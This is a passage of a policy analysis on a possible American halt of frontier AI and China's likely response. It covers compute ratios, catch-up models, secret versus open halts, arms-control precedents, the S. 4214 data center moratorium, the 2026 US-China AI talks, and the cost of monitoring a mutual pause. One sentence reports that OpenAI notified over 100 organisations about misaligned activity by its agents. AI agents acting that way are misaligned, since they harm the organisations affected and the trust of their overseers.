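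A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. This might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because researchers cannot use extra chips with full efficiency (1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5, the same discount that Gan applies). The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one with less than a third of the computing power it would otherwise use for research. It could also use twice as much computing power for research as its Chinese counterpart, extend its lead and still have plenty left for safety and security.

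Parrack thinks the United States would also keep an advantage in using AI. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States put in the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China to run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

He adds that racing has not always sped up progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these problems. It would also give laboratories time to protect their secrets. Without that protection, China could acquire much of the American lead overnight.

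This is a good argument for pacing but a much weaker one for a halt. While a halt lasts, a laboratory forbidden to do any frontier research gains nothing from having nine times as many chips. The extra chips would help it recover afterwards, as in Gan's model, but would not stop China from catching up during the halt.

America's estimated lead over China is smaller in models than in chips. Bessent said in April that American AI was only three to six months ahead (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the lead at several months or more.

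| What is compared | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Best models** | 3–6 months | Bessent, in Curtis |
| **Best models** | At least several months | Anthropic |
| **Total computing power for AI** | About 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| **Computing power of a leading laboratory** | About 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |
| **New computing power from Nvidia and Huawei, 2026** | About 25 to 1 | Anthropic |
| **New computing power from Nvidia and Huawei, 2027** | About 50 to 1 | Anthropic |

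Parrack considers three objections to his argument. One is that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. Suppose five equal companies shared all the American computing power and China put all of its computing power into a single project. Each American company would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, and by the square-root rule its research would be about a third faster than China's.

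Another objection is that export controls might fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) reports projections by the think tank IFP of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, the overall American advantage could shrink to about 2 to 1. A halt might add to the pressure for such sales, because American developers would need fewer chips for training and Nvidia would look for other buyers.

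Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. With a lead of only a few months, a small measurement error could be enough to cause this. Officials can compare the models both countries have released, but neither side knows exactly what the other's laboratories have not released.

Astral Codex Ten makes a related case for ordinary safety laws. It estimates that the disclosure, testing and whistleblower rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. The estimate is rough, but the advantage would shrink only a little more even if the true cost were several times higher. This argument works against the view that competition with China is a reason to oppose all safety rules, but it does not apply to a standard strict enough to stop development.

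### What if China depends on American models?

A lead of only a few months is odd for a country with nine times the computing power. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage should give a lead of one to two years. Anthropic attributes the smaller lead to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells the models it wants to protect, so it has an interest in this explanation.

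Bessent also accepts part of this argument. He told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil from closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The online essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow progress everywhere without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories have also pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models, which nobody has done.

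In Gan's model, both views can be right at different times. A follower that depends heavily on the leader slows down when the leader halts, but it can still learn from what the leader has already made. American models would probably stay on sale during a halt, so Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them until they had little left to gain. Their dependence would delay them from overtaking American laboratories, perhaps by months, but could prevent it only if they could not make progress on their own.

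If a standard applied only at release, Chinese laboratories would lose access to new American models while American companies kept improving theirs in private. That might well preserve the American lead, as *America First* suggests, but it would not halt frontier development.

### Would China relax or hurry?

A state's knowledge of its rival can change how much risk the state takes. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Gan summarises, modelled states choosing how safely to develop a dangerous technology. They varied what the states knew about each other's capabilities and examined how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the danger.

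An example with invented numbers suggests why a halt could lead China either to work carefully or to cut corners on safety. Suppose China gets 5 points for surviving and another 10 for winning the race. Cutting corners makes it more likely to win but brings a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing.

| What the rival learns | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if it cuts corners | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
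|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The leader is close and racing** | 30% | 60% | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| **The leader is far ahead and racing** | 1% | 2% | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| **The leader has halted for a few months** | 50% | 80% | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| **The leader has halted for years** | 90% | 95% | 14.0 | 11.6 |

A rival has little reason to risk a disaster during a long halt, because it has enough time to win carefully, but it hurries during a short one because its chance to get ahead will soon end. Nuclear powers similarly rushed to finish their tests before an expected ban. If the comparison is roughly right, a halt that looks fragile could be more dangerous than one that looks durable, which would count against an agency standard that officials can drop in weeks.

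Relaxation might not last either. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies in the United States and China release models faster and governments more reluctant to pass safety rules. A long American halt would eventually create such a race, once Chinese laboratories had caught up and American laboratories were preparing to restart.

### Would hiding the halt help?

In Gan's model, a rival that is already racing at full speed catches up in 12 months whether or not it knows that the leader has stopped. A government might prefer a de facto halt that it never explained if openness is the problem, but secrecy would not slow the rival in that case.

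Keeping a halt secret helps only if the rival would work harder once it knew about the halt. Suppose, in the simpler version of the model, that the rival does 50% more research after learning of the halt.

| When the rival learns of the halt | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|
| **Never** | 12.0 |
| **After six months** | 10.5 |
| **At once** | 9.7 |

Hiding the halt for six months would gain the leader less than one month. The rival's extra effort in the early months partly replaces progress it would have made anyway by copying, so delaying that effort does not slow the rival much.

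Six months may also be optimistic. Chinese laboratories study American models closely and would soon notice that no better ones were appearing. Thousands of employees would know that large training runs had stopped, and some would change jobs or talk. Data centers would reveal less, because they would still be busy serving customers. China might also mistake the silence for a secret program and race harder.

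A hidden halt also gives up whatever good an open one might do. In the example about cutting corners, a rival takes the dangerous course if it thinks the leader is close and still racing, but not if it knows of a long halt. Astral Codex Ten adds that China has its own debate about whether it is in a position to prioritise safety, and that a clear American signal might help the advocates of caution there. They would find it hard to cite a halt that Washington kept secret.

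Secrecy therefore protects a halting state best against a rival that has spare capacity, would use it to exploit a halt and is slow to notice one. China is probably not slow to notice, and its spare capacity is limited.

### Does China's pace follow American policy?

No American government has halted frontier AI, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns chips. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of computing power as a chief obstacle and blame export controls for it. American policy clearly affects China's pace by changing what its laboratories can buy. A laboratory that already uses every chip it has could not respond to an American halt by training much more, although it could move some chips from serving customers to research.

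Anthropic notes that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its main chip investment fund years before the United States restricted chip exports. China set these goals for its own reasons, so it would probably not drop them if American laboratories stopped, and it would not need an American halt as a reason to pursue them.

Some evidence also suggests that China is not pushing hard to reach the frontier first. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid a bubble, while the United States has bet historic sums on frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on personal conversations, describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts models a year or two behind the best and tries to win by putting them to use sooner. If that account is correct, an American halt might change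 Chinese plans little at first, though it might also tempt Beijing to aim for a lead that had seemed out of reach.

Chinese officials have not offered to slow down in return. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that in September the Foreign Ministry pushed back against American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". The ministry was responding to private companies whose own government had rejected the idea, so it might respond differently to an actual American halt.

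The evidence gives little reason to expect a sudden Chinese sprint, but China could catch up without one, which limits how long the United States could safely stop alone. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would still pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

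## Can an open halt be turned into a mutual one?

Lifland wants the United States to stop first and then ask China to follow. Others who want a halt would negotiate before anyone stops. Under a third approach, taken from Cold War psychology, the two countries would slow down in small alternating steps. The three approaches differ mainly in who takes a risk first, but all aim at a reciprocal halt, one that a state adopts in return for another's.

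### Pausing first

Lifland wants American negotiators to try very hard to get an international slowdown once American laboratories have paused. He names two possible models for the agreement, his own group's Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and the laboratories slowly resumed work, the United States would, under his plan, also look for ways to slow China down.

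Stopping before negotiating shows that a state is willing to stop, whereas a government can offer to stop if its rival does even when it expects the rival to refuse. It also settles who goes first, a question that can hold up talks for years. The Soviet announcement of 1958 got an American offer in under five months.

But China would have good reason to prolong the talks. In Gan's model of catching up, a halted leader stays ahead for about 12 months but loses about 60% of its lead in the first six, so American negotiators would have less to offer at each session. SALT I, the first agreement to limit nuclear missiles, took two and a half years to negotiate. A Chinese government that never meant to halt could draw out the negotiations with reasonable questions about definitions until it caught up. Lifland's test for resuming is whether China seems determined to race. That is a matter of judgement,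 and officials who had staked their careers on the talks would probably be slow to conclude that the talks had failed.

A fixed deadline would limit this danger. Congress could pass a halt that ended after six months unless China had joined by then. But a rival that expects a short halt may hurry to use the time, so the deadline could encourage the race it was meant to prevent.

### Negotiating first

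Many campaigners reject a halt by only one country. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, has a supporter of a mutual pause argue with an opponent who keeps responding as if the pause were unilateral. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China must also sign. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, who wants the major powers to declare their willingness to stop so that no country falls behind. The AI researcher David Krueger would start with company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. The supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, though Lifland wants one for a while, and so do the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

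Under this sequence, neither country has to fall behind, and the United States keeps its lead as a bargaining chip. The two governments could also prepare for a pause before they were ready to start one. The supporter in the dialogue suggests building the monitoring system and agreeing on both the red line that would trigger the pause and the control methods both sides would need to see before ending it. If an accident then frightened both governments, they would have a plan ready.

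Executives can sincerely support a conditional pause for years without slowing down, because everyone can wait for everyone else to go first. The findings in the U.S. Senate's data center moratorium bill quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. They also quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

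Bargaining chips can also become too valuable to trade. In the 1970s, Henry Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop long-range cruise missiles partly to have something to give up in arms talks, and the Pentagon then wanted to keep them. Frontier AI already has far more revenue and customers than a missile under development, and both will keep growing during negotiations.

### Small steps in turn

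The psychologist Charles Osgood described a middle way in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a series of conciliatory steps, then takes a small one on the stated date, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to respond but lets it choose how. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates just enough to restore the balance and then tries again. The state keeps its ability to defend itself throughout.

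In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against such tests. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Other factors contributed to both successes. Kennedy announced new treaty talks in the same speech, and the Soviet Union was falling apart in 1991 and had urgent reasons to gather in its weapons.

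An American president might begin by publishing the federal testing framework for AI. This would partly meet the Chinese broadcaster's demand for public proof that American rules bind American companies. Later steps could be a public register of large training runs, and then a limit on them. If China ignored an early step, the United States would have lost very little.

Small steps may also go unnoticed. Amodei has committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay those milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A six-week delay to a single pretraining run would put off dangerous capabilities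 by two or three days. A government that planned to race could accept any of these delays, so Beijing would learn little from them about American intentions. Osgood expected the steps to grow, but six steps, with two months for each reply, would take a year, and by then the models would be much stronger.

### What a conditional statute can do

A legislature can write some of this sequence into the law. An expiry date ends the halt unless the legislature renews it, which limits the loss if the rival never joins. But the rival can wait for the halt to expire, and developers can spend its last months preparing to restart.

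A snapback clause, like the one in the 1992 nuclear testing law, works only if somebody can show that a rival has done the forbidden work. India announced its test in 1998, so nobody else had to prove it, but an AI training run is much easier to deny. Governments can also dispute whether a snapback is valid. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

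A legislature can also pass a halt that begins only when the rival has adopted one. Several American states have used this device in laws that give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The laws take effect only when the states that have passed them have enough electoral votes to decide an election, so a state gives up nothing until the others act.

Conditions make a halt easier for both racers and restrainers to pass. The table adds three conditional laws to the worked example on signalling, which had 300 restrainers and 700 racers. The numbers are again invented.

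| Form of the statute | Restrainers who pass it | Racers who pass it | Chance that the state is a restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No conditions** | 150 | 35 | 0.81 |
| **Snapback on evidence that both sides can check** | 210 | 70 | 0.75 |
| **Snapback whenever the president decides** | 210 | 210 | 0.50 |
| **Starts only after the rival halts** | 240 | 350 | 0.41 |

Every condition makes the signal less credible, and a snapback at the president's discretion leaves it with almost no credibility. But a snapback also reduces what a rival can gain by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone is worth 5 points and a mutual halt only 4, so no assurance persuades the rival to stop. With a snapback, the rival races alone only until the other side detects this, and then both race for 2 points each. If detection comes a quarter of the way through, racing against a restrainer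 is worth 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.75 points, and the rival does better to halt if it is more than 62% sure that it faces a restrainer.

The rival halts under the snapback with a checkable trigger, which leaves it 75% sure, but races under the unconditional statute, which leaves it 81% sure. If the other side needed half of the period to catch the rival cheating, the rival would have to be 80% sure before halting, and the snapback would fail too. A condition can therefore improve the offer by more than it weakens the signal if the trigger is precise and somebody can detect cheating quickly.

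A law that takes effect only after the rival halts is the weakest evidence of intent. It could still lead to a mutual halt if the rival passed a law with the same condition and both took effect on the same day, because neither state would then have to stop alone. Both states would still need inspectors to check that the other had stopped.

### The data center bill and its export clause

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, is the clearest American attempt to tie a halt to foreign laws. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. The Senate text covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

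The building moratorium would last until Congress passed a set of safeguards and expressly ended it. Under these safeguards, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release, and the gains from AI would have to reach workers. New data centers would have to create union jobs and get the consent of nearby communities, and they could not take subsidies, raise electricity bills or harm the environment.

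Section 4 of the bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ban certain exports to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to those safeguards. The ban would cover chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the ban as a way to stop a global race.

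However, the export clause requires comparable safeguards, not a matching moratorium. With such safeguards, China could qualify for American chips while it kept building data centers. A halt alone might not be enough if China had no rule about union jobs. The bill accepts regulations as well as statutes, so a foreign government could meet the test with a safety standard, without declaring a halt.

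The clause would also be hard to apply. The export ban would start on the day of enactment, before the United States had the safeguards itself, so foreign governments would have to compare their laws with American ones that did not yet exist. The bill sets no procedure for judging what is comparable. The Commerce Department would presumably decide, and could be strict with China and lenient with Japan. Even allies would lose their supply of American chips if they lacked such laws.

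The clause puts less pressure on China than it appears to. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few because it was building up its own chip industry. Threatening to withhold chips that China hardly buys gives it little reason to pass a law. Offering better chips might give it more reason, but the bill doesn't do that, and a country that met the bill's test would still face every other export control.

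The clause is an ambiguous signal of restraint. It would cost American chipmakers a good deal of foreign business, which a government interested only in profit would avoid. But a government that wanted to win the race would also like to cut off its rivals' chips. The building moratorium is better evidence of restraint because it hurts the American industry directly. It has no snapback, so even if China doubled its construction, the moratorium would stand until Congress voted to end it.

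The reporting rules would be more useful to a suspicious rival. The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its energy use and infrastructure needs, and could inspect sites to verify the information. Chinese analysts could compare the reports with satellite images.

Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee that day. The Senate has taken no other action on it so far. House members introduced the same bill in June.

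### How Beijing read a slowdown that came with chip controls

China has already responded to one American proposal that combined restraint at home with restrictions abroad. Amodei's September essay set out three steps towards pacing: Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers.

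Two days later, the state-run Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The newspaper also quoted three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but wanted to use restrictions to slow China down and openly sought a bigger American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

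Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Some of the response was surely propaganda, but Xiang's summary of the proposal is fair. Chinese commentators had read American motives in much the same way before. Ahead of the September summit, Asia Times reported that they thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected tighter controls to follow, and thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

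Amodei has a serious reason to want both measures. The United States can slow down safely only if it has a lead, and chip controls help preserve one. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. But these controls also make a pause look like containment to Beijing. Washington could try to separate a halt from containment by keeping its existing controls and adding none when it announced the halt. This would make the offer more believable, but Washington would have to accept more risk.

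### What the talks of 2026 produced

While officials traded accusations, the two presidents kept meeting, and in Beijing in May they agreed to start government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first of their kind under Trump.

China and the United States have wanted different things from talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in an earlier dialogue, China seemed to see AI as another subject that could steady the relationship, as climate once did, while Washington treated the talks as specialised risk management. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, set thresholds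 and act on what they find.

The Washington summit in late September produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a line of communication for AI incidents, according to a White House announcement reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nobody explained what would count as an incident, or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

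On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest start on shared safety standards. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

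Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Bessent said the two sides also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. This extends a narrower agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

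None of these results slows down any laboratory. They look a little like Osgood's small steps, but each required almost nothing of either side, and the new chip restrictions were a step in the opposite direction. China has not offered to halt or slow its own development, and no American president has called a halt that it could match. If a halt ever came, the incident channel might still be useful. A government that detected a suspicious training run could ask about it before using a snapback clause, and so avoid restarting a race over a mistake. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

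### Why a mutual halt gets harder to keep

Gan uses a game between a leader and a follower to study how long an agreement could last if the talks eventually succeed and both countries stop. Each country decides whether to take part, pays to monitor the other, and could secretly advance. If it catches the other advancing in time, it restarts its own development. A country's response window is the time it has to react before a rival's breakout becomes decisive.

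Cooperation is possible only if two conditions hold. First, monitoring must be good enough that neither country expects to gain from a secret advance, which takes more monitoring when the response window is shorter. Second, monitoring must cost each country no more than it gains from the agreement through lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs. In Gan's example, both conditions hold as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth.

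The window shrinks even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause to serve customers and do safety research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles potential research speed every year. The follower stays just as far behind the leader, but could close the gap faster if it broke the agreement.

| Months into the pause | Speed of the follower's own research, if it cheated | Months it would need to catch up |
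|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 × | 12.0 |
| **12** | 2 × | 8.6 |
| **18.9** | 3 × | 6.9 |
| **24** | 4 × | 5.7 |
| **31.8** | 6.3 × | 4.2 |

Gan gives the catch-up times for the start, month 18.9 and month 24, and the other two follow from the same equations. Catch-up time falls more slowly than research speeds up because the follower also learns from the leader's past work, and the pause does not speed up that learning.

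The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement's benefits no longer outweigh its costs. If both countries also do safety research and can verify each other's, the agreement is worth more and they have less reason to cheat, so cooperation can last until month 25.5. It can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries cannot support an agreement even at the start.

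The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause frontier AI development for five years, from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest of these cases. Gan concludes that the terms of the agreement would decide whether the pause lasted that long.

This result bears on the choice between a statute and a safety standard, because monitoring costs depend on what inspectors have to check. Counting chips and operations is probably much cheaper than judging foreign safety cases. If checking a compute threshold cost what Gan assumes and checking a safety standard cost twice as much, the threshold could support cooperation for a year and a half, while the standard could not support it at all. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which is a further drawback of monitoring either one and probably a larger one for the standard.

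Growing compute shortens the window, so the two countries could also agree to stop adding chips. If neither built or upgraded data centers, the follower would still need about 12 months to catch up in the second year, unless better algorithms helped it. The building moratorium in S. 4214 is therefore more interesting than its export clause. But it would keep the window from shrinking only if China adopted one too, because otherwise China's growing stock of chips would keep reducing the time the United States has to respond.

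The exact months deserve little weight because Gan assumes the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for responding to a breakout by the leader. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so the two countries might fail to cooperate even in the first month. The more reliable finding is that a mutual halt needs better monitoring every year if it allows data centers to grow.

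### Who decides when it ends?

A government is more likely to join a halt if it knows how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None stated what would end the whole treaty. They mostly explained how a single member could withdraw.

Finke judges possible endings by four standards: accuracy, respect for each state's sovereignty, ease of verification, and precedent. Accuracy is the most important, and it means that the limits should loosen only when AI has become safer to develop. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive before AI is safe. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but a government might disagree with its verdict and resent having to wait for it.

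The paper recommends combining these. The halt would run for a fixed period, and a new international organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions for resuming. The limit on training compute would then rise in stages. In extraordinary circumstances a state could withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the quickest construction of a large AI data center has taken so far. That is fairly short, since only about 28% of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements were four months or less.

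The American bills would let the United States decide by itself when to end its halt. Congress alone would decide when the moratorium in S. 4214 had served its purpose, and the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end when a new American department was ready. China could copy either law, but it would then be relying on the United States not to restart without it. For a halt to be mutual, both governments would need control over when it ends.

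Safety standards might be more useful for deciding when to ease a mutual halt than for starting one. The two countries could halt at a numerical limit, which inspectors can check, and raise it for both of them when their experts agree that a method of making AI safe works. Neither country would get a head start if its own company passed first. The experts could take years to agree, but until they did, inspectors would only have to enforce the numerical limit.

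A notice period protects only against a state that leaves openly. A government could prepare in secret, announce its withdrawal and begin training long before the four months were up. The Soviet Union gave two days' warning when it ended the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961.
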